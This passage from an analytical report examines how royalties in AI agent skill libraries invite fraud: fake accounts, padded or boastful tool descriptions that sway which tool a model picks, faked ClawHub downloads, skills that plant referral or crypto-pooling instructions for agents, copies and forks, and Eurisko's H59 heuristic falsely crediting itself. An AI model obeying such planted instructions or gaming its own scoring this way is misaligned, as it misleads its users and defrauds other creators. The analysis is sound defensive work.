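Under the definition of fraud-proofness, a fake account can make any number of calls. Yu (2026), in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*, objects that real platforms detect and remove the most obvious fakes. In Yu's model, each fake account can therefore make at most L calls without being detected. Creators decide how many fake accounts to buy, and each costs c times the subscription fee, where c is greater than 1.

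If detection is good enough, every creator does best to stay honest, whatever the others do. The condition is

L ≤ A × (1 + ξ / (1 − d)), with ξ = (c − α) / α,

where A is the average number of calls per genuine user and d is the smallest creator's share of genuine calls. With many small creators, d is close to zero. In the first example, with 1,000 users who make 100 calls each, suppose a fake account costs $11, the subscription plus a dollar for setting it up. Then ξ is 0.57 and the limit is 157 calls. This is the point at which calls worth seven cents each would pay for the account.

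Yu points out that a platform can raise the limit by making fake accounts more expensive, for example with identity checks. But doubling the cost to $22 only doubles the limit, to 314 calls. If 10,000 calls could escape detection, a fake account would have to cost $700.

The condition is hard to meet even in music. Listeners in the French data average about 500 streams a month. With the same costs relative to the fee, the platform would have to catch every fake account with more than about 800 streams a month. At three minutes a song, that is 80 minutes a day, which many honest listeners presumably exceed.

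When detection is weaker than this, some creators cheat. Yu shows that there is then exactly one stable outcome, in which those with the smallest genuine shares cheat and each of them buys enough to reach the same total. Fake calls still can't grow without limit, because each one reduces the value of all the others until another account isn't worth its cost. The ratio of all calls to genuine calls never exceeds

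V = (L − A) / (ξ × A).

Yu calls this reassuring, but the bound can be very high. With 10,000 undetected calls per account, V is about 173. Suppose the library has 1,000 real users and 1,000 creators, none with more than 17% of genuine calls. In Yu's model, all the creators would then cheat, and together they would buy about 1,720 fake accounts. They would spend about $18,900 on these accounts and get back about $12,000 through the pool. The loss of about $6,900 would use up nearly all of the $7,000 that real users provide, leaving about $117 for all the creators together. The platform would gain about $5,200 from its cut of the fake accounts' fees, just as it gains from self-calls under a per-call fee.

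Yu also shows that fraud can make the outcome fairer, in the sense that the poorest creator earns more. In this example, a creator with no genuine calls would earn a fraction of a cent instead of nothing.

Minimum thresholds may not help either. At the end of 2023, Spotify announced that a track must have at least 1,000 streams in the past year to earn royalties. In Yu's model, a low threshold changes nothing, because cheats already buy more than enough calls to pass it. A slightly higher one leads them to buy just enough extra calls to qualify, which leaves every creator worse off. Yu doesn't analyse very high thresholds, which would also exclude many honest creators. If a skill library paid only for skills above some number of calls, cheats could respond in the same way.

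Yu's remedy is to mix the two rules. The platform pays a fraction w of royalties by pro-rata division and the rest by per-user division. Honesty is again best for everyone if

w ≤ 1 / ((1 − d) × V).

If only 200 calls per account escape detection, V is 1.75, so the library can pay up to 57% of royalties pro rata. If 10,000 calls escape, the limit falls to about 0.6%, and almost all royalties are divided per user.

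### Agents that make thousands of honest calls

Yu's defence depends on fake accounts having to behave much like average users, and skills differ most from music in this respect. A stream typically counts after 30 seconds, so one listener can produce at most 2,880 a day. An agent has no such limit, and a company may legitimately run the same skill thousands of times overnight. If the library removed every account with 10,000 calls, it would remove some of its most active customers.

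In the example with 100 heavy users, the average is about 1,000 calls. If accounts cost $11 each, Yu's condition would require the library to catch every fake account that makes more than about 1,600 calls. But the honest companies make 10,000 calls each, so a cheat could do the same with a fake account and receive about $69. The library could not identify the fake by counting calls. A library whose users vary this much should assume pro-rata division is open to fraud, unless it has strong evidence about who its customers are.

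Ghosh and colleagues' results for UserProp hold for skills too, because they don't depend on how many calls an agent makes. They require each fake account to pay the full fee. Free trials would therefore cause the same losses as free credits do under per-call fees, unless the library pays royalties only from fees it has received. Stolen payment cards would remain a problem, because the cheat doesn't bear the cost.

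Much of the difference between the two rules comes from the flat fee. If each user's fee were proportional to their calls, each creator would earn the same under pro-rata and per-user division. At $10 per 100 calls, the cheat with 10,000 calls would pay $1,000 and receive $700. But this would no longer be a subscription, and many users would want a predictable bill.

A library could instead sell several plans with different call limits and keep a separate pool for each. If 70% of fees go to creators, a single fake account can't profit from pro-rata division as long as the plan's subscribers use, on average, at least about 70% of their limit. Most subscribers probably use much less than that, so per-user division within each plan would be safer. Its payments would also be less uneven than in one large pool, because the heaviest users would pay for a larger plan.

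## Real calls that add no value or pay the wrong creator

A count of uses can reward the wrong thing even when every user is genuine. An early example comes from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built at Stanford University to make discoveries in fields such as circuit design and number theory. Eurisko worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could write new ones. It gave each idea and heuristic a score called "Worth". According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, the maximum score was 1,000, and Eurisko also recorded which heuristic had created each new concept.

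One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes the team's excitement and then its puzzlement, because nobody could see what H59 was doing so well. Whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, even though it had contributed nothing to the conjecture.

This was hard to fix because heuristics could change any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard against such tricks. Lenat eventually added a small part of the code that heuristics could not change. A skill library has a similar weakness if it uses the author's name in a skill file to decide whom to pay, since anyone who copies the file can change the name.

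Such failures are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described the problem in monetary policy in 1975. In its popular form, the law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants, and each can affect a library that rewards calls:

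- Regressional: calls depend partly on luck, such as a mention in a popular tutorial, so the skills with the most calls also tend to be the luckiest. In the simplest statistical model, if luck causes half the variation in calls, it also accounts for half of a top skill's lead on average.
- Extremal: a link that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. A skill with 300 calls a month is probably more useful than one with 30, but a skill with a million calls may have a fault that makes agents keep retrying it.
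- Causal: useful skills attract calls, but giving a skill more calls doesn't make it useful. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, offered five models a choice of two tools for placing an order that differed only in name. The models picked whichever came first in 92–100% of trials. A library can therefore raise a skill's calls just by listing it first.
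- Adversarial: creators learn what raises the count and do that instead of improving their skills.

The first three variants would occur even if every creator were honest. Royalties mainly add the fourth, because they pay creators who find ways to get their skills called without adding value.

### Descriptions written to win calls

Some creators pad the short description that an agent uses to choose a skill. Yin and colleagues found that the payment company Stripe fills its flagship skill's description with about 150 words of conditions for using the skill. Another description tells the agent to read the skill before opening a file, even if the task "looks like a one-liner".

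Padded descriptions take an estimated 20 times as many tokens as plain ones, based on selected examples. Yin and colleagues have not yet measured how common padding is across all skills.

In one working setup, Yin and colleagues measured 50 to 280 tokens per installed description. At $15 per million tokens, a 280-token description adds 0.42 cents to every message, before any discount for repeated text. The user pays this cost, not the creator, and after three messages the total exceeds a one-cent royalty.

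Skill descriptions may more often say too little than too much. *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, Imani and Ahmed, 2026) examined 238 skills from popular repositories and found only one description longer than the recommended maximum of 1,024 characters. An automated check flagged 32% of the descriptions for leaving out what the skill does, when to use it or relevant keywords. But the length limit does little to prevent padding, because 1,024 characters can hold 150 words.

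A royalty pays the same whether or not the agent needed the skill. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) reports that most of a skill's benefit comes in a narrow set of situations. A call may help finish the task, add an unhelpful step, or do harm that the agent has to correct later. A creator who tells agents to use a skill even for simple jobs will probably get more unhelpful and harmful calls.

### How wording changes which tool a model picks

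Most experiments on this question use tools, which are functions or online services that a model can call. Models choose tools from short descriptions, much as they choose skills. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 258 requests that each needed one tool and offered the model two identical copies of that tool. They edited the description of one copy and ran each request with the copies listed in both orders, because models favour the first tool listed.

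The table gives their results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, as percentages of requests. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Text added to one description | Edited tool used correctly | Original used correctly | At least one used correctly | Both used correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A usage example | 47.3% | 41.9% | 80.4% | 9% |
| "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide" | 57.9% | 45.0% | 79.1% | 24% |
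| "Developed by Google" | 66.7% | 46.5% | 78.9% | 34% |
| A claim of active maintenance | 79.7% | 18.6% | 78.7% | 20% |
| A claim to be the most effective tool, to be called whenever possible | 78.3% | 10.5% | 78.9% | 10% |
| Several edits combined | 75.6% | 6.2% | 80.6% | 1% |

A single boastful sentence led GPT-4.1 to use the edited tool more than seven times as often as the original. The combined edits raised the ratio to 12. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had similar ratios for the boast and the combined edits, but the claims about Google and user numbers had almost no effect on it. The reasoning model o4-mini responded even more strongly to the boast, correctly using the boastful tool in 87.2% of requests and the original in none.

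These edits moved calls without improving the results. GPT-4.1 handled about 80% of requests correctly whatever the descriptions said, and 81.0% when neither was edited. Suppose there are 100,000 such requests, each call pays one cent, and the library shuffles the order. With unedited descriptions, each creator would earn about $469. If one added the boastful sentence, that creator would earn $783 and the other $105.

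GPT-4.1 also often called both tools when one was enough. It did so in about a third of requests when one description included "Developed by Google". Under a per-use royalty, the caller would pay twice for the same job. Qwen2.5-7B never used both correctly when neither description was edited, so the cost of duplicates depends on the model.

Models have favourites even when nobody is trying to influence them. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, gave seven models 1,000 requests, each with a choice of five services that could do the job equally well. They measured how far the choices were from an even split:

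δ = ½ × Σᵢ |Pᵢ − 1/K|,

where K is the number of services and Pᵢ is the share of calls that service i receives. The model Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.37. With five services, that could mean 57% of calls for one and about 11% for each of the others. Most of the models tended to prefer the same services, so a creator whom one model neglects can't count on another to make up the loss. Larger models were less biased.

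Blankenstein and colleagues suggest first selecting the tools that can do the job, then picking one at random. This greatly reduced the bias in their tests and would make boasting less profitable. But if each call pays a royalty, random selection would also reward duplicates. A creator with one of five suitable skills would get 20% of the calls. After publishing four copies, they would have five of nine listings and get 56%.

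Li and colleagues tested newer models in August and September 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They changed one part of a tool's listing at a time. Changes to the names and layout of the tool's inputs had the largest and most consistent effects. When they changed the name of an email tool's "to" field to "recipient_id", the models chose that tool in only 1–10% of trials, though it did the same job as the unchanged version. The new name probably suggests an account number instead of an email address. Calling the field "receiver" made little difference.

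Descriptions that explained the inputs also tended to win calls. The effect was clear in 21 of 30 comparisons, and positive in all 21. Li and colleagues did not test boasts, so their results don't show whether a boast like the one that worked on GPT-4.1 would still work on newer models. The findings about input names apply mainly to hosted skills, because text skills have no input fields.

*Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) plans a larger experiment that will test skills directly, with 20,400 trials using two models in four coding programs. It will vary skills' names and descriptions, add near-duplicate skills, and offer up to 140 skills at once. It will also check whether having a skill available leads agents to do things the user didn't ask for.

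### Splitting and bundling

Creators can also get more calls by splitting one skill into several, so that each job brings several royalties.

But creators who split a skill can't rely on an agent to find all the pieces. Lee and colleagues calculate that if an agent has a 60% chance of using each of four relevant skills, independently of the others, it will use all four only 13% of the time. Creators would therefore write a call to the next piece into each set of instructions.

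Some skills already refer to others. Hong and colleagues found a section on related skills in 8.0% of their sample and references to nested skills in 1.7%. These references can be useful because they let several skills share one well-tested part. But a royalty would also let creators earn money by sending callers to their own skills, whether or not the job requires them. A library that banned such references to prevent this would also lose the useful ones.

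Dividing a subscription pool user by user doesn't prevent splitting either. This method is Sybil-proof only if the number of calls stays the same, and splitting a procedure increases that number. If a user calls five creators' skills once each, a creator who turns one call into five raises their share of that user's money from one fifth to five ninths.

If the library paid for each installed skill, creators would gain by bundling skills together. Yin and colleagues note that one plugin, a package that users install as a unit, can contain 20 or more skills. In the most widely used coding agent, users can't install or remove a plugin's skills separately. Someone who wanted one skill from a 20-skill plugin would have to install all 20, and the creator could collect 20 fees. A single fee for each completed job would remove this gain, but the library would have to define what counts as one job.

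### Copies, forks and wrappers

A call can also be worth its price and still pay the wrong person. This can happen in three ways:

- A copy is the same skill published under another account. Every call to it pays the copier.
- A fork is a copy with changes. The new author may have improved it a great deal or only renamed it.
- A wrapper leaves the original where it is and passes requests to it for an extra fee.

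The creator of a wrapper around a 10-cent hosted skill might charge 12 cents per call and keep 2. The original creator still gets paid, but the caller pays more for the same result. In a subscription library that divides revenue by calls, the wrapper's creator would earn as much as the original creator, because each request would count as one call to each skill. The proposed SYLVA market includes a protection against wrappers.

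Copies and forks are already widespread in free libraries. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* analysed 137,470 skills from SkillsMP, the marketplace with more than 2 million listings, using a program trained to compare each skill's description, instructions and code with those of other skills. At a strict threshold, 66.8% of the skills closely matched at least one other. Of the 1.06 million matching pairs, 95.3% were by different authors. Large accounts that republish other people's collections explain only part of this, since 56.1% of skills still had a match after the ten largest accounts were excluded.

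Exact copies are easy to find but make up a small part of the problem. They were 14.6% of the skills, and removing them would eliminate about a quarter of the redundancy the program found. Among skills with the same or similar names, 97% of the matching pairs were not identical.

Two examples from the study resemble what a creator might do for money, although neither developer had a royalty to gain. In one, a developer took another organisation's spreadsheet skill, left its 10,600 characters of instructions unchanged and added an order to load a skill from the developer's own collection. In the other, a developer took a security-testing skill, moved its 26 blocks of code into 24 separate skill files and replaced most of the text with links to them. The copy kept the original author's name. In a library that paid royalties, the first developer could collect two payments per job and the second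 many.

A match between two skills doesn't prove copying, because two people may write similar instructions for the same software. It also doesn't show which skill came first. In a test, the program correctly identified 139 of 150 known pairs, but all 11 it missed were heavily rewritten copies. Someone trying to avoid a royalty would make this kind of copy, and a language model can produce one in seconds.

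Indirect matches are also unreliable for assigning payments. If A resembles B and B resembles C, the program puts all three in one group, even if A and C have little in common. This put 61,651 skills, or 45% of those analysed, in a single group. A library that shared royalties within such groups would make thousands of unrelated authors pay one another.

### Sharing a royalty with earlier creators

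Suppose Ana writes a skill of 800 words, Ben forks it and adds 150 words, and Carla forks Ben's version and adds another 50. Callers use Carla's version, and each call pays the three creators ten cents in total. The table compares five ways to divide that money, with amounts in cents per call. It also gives Carla's income if she manipulates the split by publishing an unchanged fork of her own skill under another account, which adds a needless layer, or by registering her skill as a new work with no ancestors.

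| Rule | Ana | Ben | Carla | Carla with a needless layer | Carla if she hides her sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest version takes everything | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Equal shares | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 5 | 10 |
| Each creator keeps 70% and passes 30% back | 0.9 | 2.1 | 7 | 9.1 | 10 |
| Half to the original, the rest shared equally | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.33 | 10 |
| By number of words added | 8 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |

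If the creator of the newest version gets the whole payment, Carla doesn't need to hide her sources. But anyone can then copy her skill and keep all the income from calls to the copy.

Equal shares reward needless layers most directly. If Carla adds nine layers of her own skills above Ana's and Ben's, she gets nine elevenths of the royalty, or 8.2 cents. Passing back a fixed percentage has the same problem, because Carla passes part of the money back to herself. A fixed half for the original limits how much Carla can earn by adding layers, but gives her a stronger reason to claim that her skill is the original.

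If the royalty is divided according to how many words each creator added, an empty layer earns nothing. Any rule that pays in proportion to the amount added would do the same, since splitting the same work among more accounts doesn't change their total share. But Carla could add 1,000 needless words and raise her share from 0.5 to 5.25 cents. Unbrowse has the same problem with padded edits.

The last column is the same for every rule. A creator who successfully hides their sources keeps the whole royalty, so more generous shares for ancestors give later creators more reason to hide them. Hiding pays if

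a × R > q × L,

where a is the ancestors' share, R is the total royalty income, q is the chance of getting caught and L is the loss if caught. Suppose the ancestors' share is 30% of $10,000, and the library catches one in ten. The penalty would have to exceed $30,000 to deter hiding. Someone with a throwaway account has little to lose.

Ancestor royalties can also tempt people to claim skills that others wrote independently. If a library pays the earliest author of any similar skill, someone could publish thousands of generic procedures and wait for others to write better ones. They would then collect a share of each new skill's income without contributing to it, much as H59 added its own name as a creator of Eurisko's discoveries.

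Publication dates and links between repositories provide better evidence than similarity. But a publication date shows only who published first, and someone who copied a skill may add it to a library before the original author has heard of the library. The library would need a way for authors to dispute a claim and prove that they published earlier elsewhere, and someone would have to pay for the reviews. At a cent or less per call, many disputes would cost more to settle than the royalties involved.

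### When comparing results protects callers

Creators who win calls with misleading descriptions should lose those calls once callers can compare results. An agent that tries two skills and remembers which worked better doesn't need to rely on their descriptions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes existing methods that choose skills using feedback or past success. Faghih and colleagues suggest collecting usage records from many agents so that agents can learn from each other's experience. But people who gain from calls could also submit false records.

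Models can also choose well when they can see a relevant difference between tools beforehand. Li and colleagues offered two email tools, only one of which could send a copy to a second person. When the request asked for a copy, all five models chose the suitable tool in every valid trial, even when it came second in the list. But after the researchers renamed that tool's address field "recipient_id", three models chose it in only 53–67% of trials.

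A library can make padded descriptions less effective by searching each skill's full instructions as well as its description. *SkillRouter* (2026) tested search methods on about 80,000 skills and found that they were 37–44 percentage points less accurate when they couldn't use the instructions. However, creators could start padding the instructions too.

Comparing skills works better when the caller repeats a job often and the skills differ a lot. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 20 tries of each skill to distinguish an 80% success rate from a 40% one, and about 290 to distinguish 80% from 70%. A company that makes 10,000 similar calls a month could run that many tries in two days, but someone who files an obscure tax form once a year could not.

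The caller must also be able to tell whether a result is good. A failed web search is obvious, but an error in a contract may go unnoticed for years. And whoever compares skills must have a reason to save money. In a subscription library, extra calls cost the caller nothing, so an agent may keep using five skills where one would do. Comparing skills only with one another also misses jobs that the agent could have done just as well with no skill. Finding those jobs takes a separate test.

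A caller who pays by use can detect both wrappers and needless splitting by comparing the total cost of a finished job. But this doesn't protect authors from copies. A copy gives the same results as the original, and its publisher can charge less because someone else wrote it. Callers who are better at comparing results and prices will switch to the copy faster.

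## Fake users, fake downloads and mutual favours: recorded cases

Creators can also raise their counts without real users. There is no well-documented case of skill royalty fraud, because hardly any such royalties have paid out real money. The closest evidence comes from two tests of a skill library's download count, a criminal case over music royalties, and a scheme that rewarded open-source programmers with digital tokens.

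### Fake downloads on ClawHub

ClawHub is OpenClaw's public skill library. Skills with more downloads appear higher in its search results, and in early 2026 security researchers twice showed that these downloads were easy to fake. The reward for faking them was a higher ranking rather than a payment, so neither case tested a royalty system.

Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, ran the first test when OpenClaw was still called Clawdbot. He published a skill containing a harmless backdoor, a hidden way into a computer, and then requested the download over and over. He told the technology site The Stack that the library neither limited requests nor checked for repeat downloads by the same person. The count passed 4,000 and the skill reached the top of the download chart. Developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the test.

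ClawHub did have such checks by the time the security company Silverfort examined its code. It limited the number of requests and ignored repeat downloads of a skill by the same user or internet address within an hour. But Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* explains that the programmers had accidentally left a second route to the download counter open to the public, with no checks.

Silverfort published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars, then sent more than 20,000 fake download requests for it. Within minutes the skill ranked first in its category, though not in the whole library. Over six days it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies. Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March 2026, and the OpenClaw team fixed it within 24 hours.

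Silverfort could count these runs because its skill included a script that sent the user's name and network domain to its server. So the creator of a downloaded skill can sometimes measure its use, but a library could hardly pay royalties based on those reports, since the creator controls the script.

Neither researcher published a similar skill without fake downloads for comparison, so it isn't clear how many of the real users came because of the inflated count. The 3,900 runs may also have come from fewer than 3,900 users, because one agent can run a skill many times.

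If each run had earned a royalty of one cent, Silverfort would have collected $39 in six days. At Skill Asset Protocol's demonstration price of 25 cents, it would have collected $975, though a fee would have put off some users. Almost all of either sum would have been profit, because the fake downloads cost next to nothing. But if each fake download had cost $0.0025, like the self-calls in the earlier example, Silverfort would have spent $50 to earn at most $39 from the one-cent royalty.

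### Agents that choose by popularity

Silverfort also asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent picked Silverfort's skill and gave its top score as the reason. ClawHub bases this score on both a skill's downloads and how well it matches the request, so Silverfort's fake downloads had raised the score that the agent treated as evidence of quality.

One request doesn't show how often agents make this mistake, but they could spread it faster than people do. People differ in what they notice and whom they trust, so some will skip the most popular entry. Thousands of copies of the same agent, given the same scores, will tend to make the same choice. Each real download then adds to the count and makes the next agent more likely to choose the skill. An agent can also search for a skill, install it and run it without a person looking at the listing.

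Even if the agent never saw the download count, fake downloads could also get a skill called more often by moving it up the list, because models tend to pick skills listed higher.

Some creators have already tried to make money from skills on ClawHub without a royalty. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the library between February and May 2026 and found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked, including two of this kind.

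One skill offered to compare banks, brokers and currency exchanges. Each time it ran, it fetched a list of about 60 products and instructed the agent to use the author's referral links, which could earn the author a commission. The author could change the list at any time, so the skill might recommend one product when a user installed it and a different one later.

The other skill told agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet to launch a new token. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy tokens at the lowest price before giving any to the agents. The token then went on public sale, where outsiders could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for ordinary demand.

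This second case matters for any library that measures popularity by counting different payers, because the agents could belong to many real people with separate wallets and still all follow one creator's instructions. Unit 42 doesn't say how much either skill earned. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts involved.

### Bots that played AI-made songs

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, collected millions of dollars in royalties by using fake accounts to stream songs that almost nobody heard. *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), the US Department of Justice indictment that began the criminal case, describes how the scheme worked between 2017 and 2024. Streaming services divided a share of their revenue in proportion to streams, so Smith could earn far more from a fake account than it cost him.

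Smith opened accounts under invented names and used software to play his own songs on them continuously. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts. In October 2017 he emailed himself an estimate of what a smaller number could earn:

| | Smith's estimate |
|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,040 |
| Songs per account per day | 636 |
| Streams per day | 661,440 |
| Average royalty per stream | $0.005 |
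| Royalties per day | $3,307 |
| Royalties per year | About $1.2 million |

Each account would have played a song about every two and a quarter minutes, day and night, and earned about $95 a month. Smith bought family plans because they cost less per account than individual ones. Between about 2020 and 2023 he put $1.3 million of his royalties onto the debit cards that paid for the accounts.

If Smith's accounts ran as planned, each played about 19,000 songs a month. In the earlier example, a service had to catch every fake account once each played more than about 800 songs a month. Smith's planned rate was more than twenty times that, yet the scheme lasted for years.

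Smith worried more about the number of streams per song than the number per account. In one email, he warned that a song with too many streams "comes down". He first used a music publicist's catalogue. He also tried to sell fake streams to other musicians for a fee or a share of their royalties, but neither gave him enough songs.

In 2018 Smith began working with the head of an AI music company, which later agreed to supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month. The company would receive $2,000 a month or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater. It eventually supplied hundreds of thousands of songs, and Smith gave them randomly generated titles and artist names.

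By June 2019 Smith was reporting income of about $110,000 a month. In February 2024 he boasted of more than 4 billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or about 0.3 cents per stream. If he had 200,000 songs, each would have averaged about 4,000 streams a year, above Spotify's later minimum of 1,000, although his streams were spread over several services.

A distributor warned Smith about one song in March 2018. That October, after several services had reported abuse, it said it would remove his releases. In 2019 a streaming service concluded that he had faked streams. Smith denied everything each time and demanded proof. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, a non-profit that distributes some songwriters' royalties in the United States, did not halt its payments to him until March and April 2023. According to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud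 scheme* (2026), the bots produced 80.9 million streams in one month of 2023. At 0.3 cents each, these would have been worth about $243,000.

Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026. On 6 October Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, calls Smith's conviction the first for streaming fraud in the United States and says prosecutors had sought nearly four years.

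The indictment alleged more than $10 million in fraudulent royalties. Smith agreed to give up $8,091,843.64, according to Bitdefender, another security company. His lawyers argued that the scheme had little effect on other musicians, which prosecutors and industry groups disputed. Under pro-rata division, the money comes from other musicians, but each loses a very small part of their income, so few would notice or have reason to investigate.

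### How common fake streams are

Recent figures differ widely between services:

| Source | Period | Share of streams that were fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Study of services in France | Published in 2023 | At least 1–3% |
| Deezer | 2025 | 8% |
| Apple Music | 2025 | Less than 0.5% |

The French figure comes from the country's national music centre, which used data from Spotify, Deezer, Qobuz and several distributors, according to RightsTech's *Streaming fraud accounts for at least 1-3% of plays in France* (2023). The other two come from Deezer, in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), and from Apple's head of music, in an interview that RouteNote (2026) reports. All these figures depend on how much fraud the services detect. A low rate could mean that a service has little fraud or that it misses a lot, so the difference between Deezer and Apple doesn't show which service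 is harder to cheat.

Deezer also found that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated songs were fraudulent in 2025. The share varied from month to month (Deezer, 2026). These songs made up only 1–3% of all streams, so they accounted for at most about 2.6 percentage points of the 8% of streams that Deezer found to be fraudulent. At least two-thirds of the fraud it detected must therefore have involved other music.

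Streaming services have responded by withholding royalties for fake streams. Apple Music did this for up to 2 billion streams in 2025, worth an estimated $17 million (Ross 2026, *Apple Music says it demonetised two billion “fraudulent” music streams last year*). Apple also raised its fines (9to5Mac, *Apple Music doubles the penalty for fraudulent streaming*). Someone who fakes $1 million worth of streams can now owe up to $500,000 (iDrop News, *Two Billion Fake Streams*).

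Deezer excludes the AI-generated songs it detects from its recommendations. In July 2026 it said it would also take down those used for fraud and those with no streams for six months. It was then receiving about 90,000 AI-generated songs a day. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that by the end of August Deezer had detected more than 42 million since the start of 2025.

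Royalties are only one reason to fake streams. The French music centre's study, CNM (2023), also lists chart positions, recommendations, playlist places and more leverage in contract negotiations. Withholding royalties leaves these other benefits in place unless the service also removes the fake streams from its charts and recommendations.

The same study lists harming a competitor as another motive. Someone can buy fake streams for a rival's song to get it removed from the charts or the service. A skill library that automatically suspended skills with suspicious calls would allow the same attack, because someone other than the creator could make the calls.

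### Packages published to earn tokens

The npm registry is a shared collection of free software packages, similar to a skill library. A separate project, tea.xyz, promised to reward open-source programmers with its own digital currency, TEA. TechRadar's *Amazon researchers uncover major token farming malware scam* suggests that the people who flooded npm may have wanted to fake their impact scores to earn more TEA.

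Some people responded by publishing packages that did nothing useful. Each contained a small file linking it to a digital wallet where tea.xyz could send any reward. Many also contained scripts that created and published more packages under random names. OSV's *MAL-2025-181142* (2025), a record of one such package in a public database of software flaws, gives the purpose as inflating developers' reputation scores.

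The packages also listed one another as dependencies, meaning software they need in order to run, which made each package look useful to others. If one person publishes 100 packages and each lists the other 99, every package appears to have 99 users, for a total of 9,900 links. Doubling the number of packages to 200 roughly quadruples the number of links, to 39,800, even though nobody has used any of the packages.

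Researchers at the software security company Sonatype reported 15,000 of these packages in April 2024. Later reports found about 80,000 from 18 accounts, an average of more than 4,400 each, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign*. If the score had given each account equal weight, however many packages it published, publishing so many would have been much less useful unless the publishers opened more accounts.

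Researchers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, found the rest with a new automatic check, which they began using on 24 October 2025. By 12 November they had identified more than 150,000 packages. According to AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign*, the check looked for the tea.xyz file, copied or nearly empty code, predictable names and packages that depended on one another in a circle. The file alone doesn't prove abuse, since an honest programmer could also want the reward, but the people behind the flood had to include it to claim payment.

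The researchers reported the packages to the Open Source Security Foundation, which gave each one a public identifier, on average within 30 minutes. Other security tools could then recognise and block them. AWS gives no total for the tokens the publishers collected, so the case shows how many packages people will publish in the hope of a reward, but not whether doing so was profitable.

The npm registry hadn't offered the reward, but it had to store and deliver the packages, and its users had to search through them. An outside project could burden a skill library in the same way by rewarding creators based on the library's public counts, even if the library itself pays nothing.

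### What made each count cheap to raise

| Count | Cost of adding one more | What the cheat still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads on ClawHub | One web request | A skill that looked useful |
| Music streams | A little computing, once the account was paid for | Many accounts and many songs |
| Links between npm packages | Another line in an automatically written file | Many packages and a wallet |

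Silverfort's test relied on a programming mistake in ClawHub's counter, which accepted requests without checking who sent them. The OpenClaw team corrected it in a day. Streaming services could not fix their problem the same way because their counters were working correctly. Smith's accounts had paid subscriptions and did play the songs. Extra streams were cheap because the subscriptions had no limit on plays.

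Links between npm packages were also easy to create because authors could publish both packages themselves, without an outside user or a payment. A skill library would have the same weakness if it ranked or rewarded skills by how many other skills refer to them.

Automatic production made the last two schemes much larger. Smith's main difficulty was finding enough songs, and he solved it only by making a deal with an AI company. Someone who wanted to spread fake calls over thousands of skills would not need such a partner, because an ordinary language model can write the skills. The accounts would be harder to get. Smith had to pay people to type in names and addresses, and he spent more than a million dollars of his royalties on the accounts.

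## Checking a payment record for self-dealing

When callers pay for each use, a library can search the payment records for creators who pay themselves. Nobody appears to have published such an audit of a skill library. The best example comes from x402, a protocol that lets software pay for single web requests. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling et al., July 2026) examined 136.7 million payments and found that 85% went from a wallet to itself or to another wallet in the same linked group.

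### What an x402 payment leaves behind

The buyer's program gets a price, signs an authorisation to pay it and repeats the request, as in Skill Asset Protocol's demonstration. Payment is usually in USDC, a currency linked to the dollar. With x402, an intermediary called a facilitator then checks the signature, submits the payment to a blockchain and pays the network's fee. Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* describes a sequence in which the server sends the result only after this step, so the payment record can't show whether anything useful arrived.

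The blockchain publicly records the amount, time and two wallets of each payment, but not who controls the wallets. Anyone can open as many wallets as they like, so a payment from the seller's own second wallet looks the same as one from a customer.

### Sorting the payments

Ling and colleagues studied 280 days of payments, up to 23 June 2026, on Base, a blockchain built by Coinbase. They worked in four steps:

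1. They identified the x402 payments. Base doesn't label them, so the researchers kept payments that carried the mark of a signed authorisation and went through one of 30 known facilitators.
2. They found the true payer. The facilitator's wallet appears as the sender because it submits the payment, but the real payer is the wallet that signed the authorisation.
3. They grouped wallets that seemed to belong together. Wallets joined a group if one source had funded them and funded almost nobody else, or if their addresses shared a pattern of characters that was very unlikely to be chance.
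4. They checked whether the payer and the recipient were in the same group, and whether any money left that group.

The total depends enormously on which payments are counted. Payments with the authorisation mark came to $772 million, which includes activity by shops and trading venues that use the same kind of signature. All the USDC ever sent by wallets that had relayed such a payment came to $42.3 billion. Payments with both the mark and a known facilitator came to $44.1 million.

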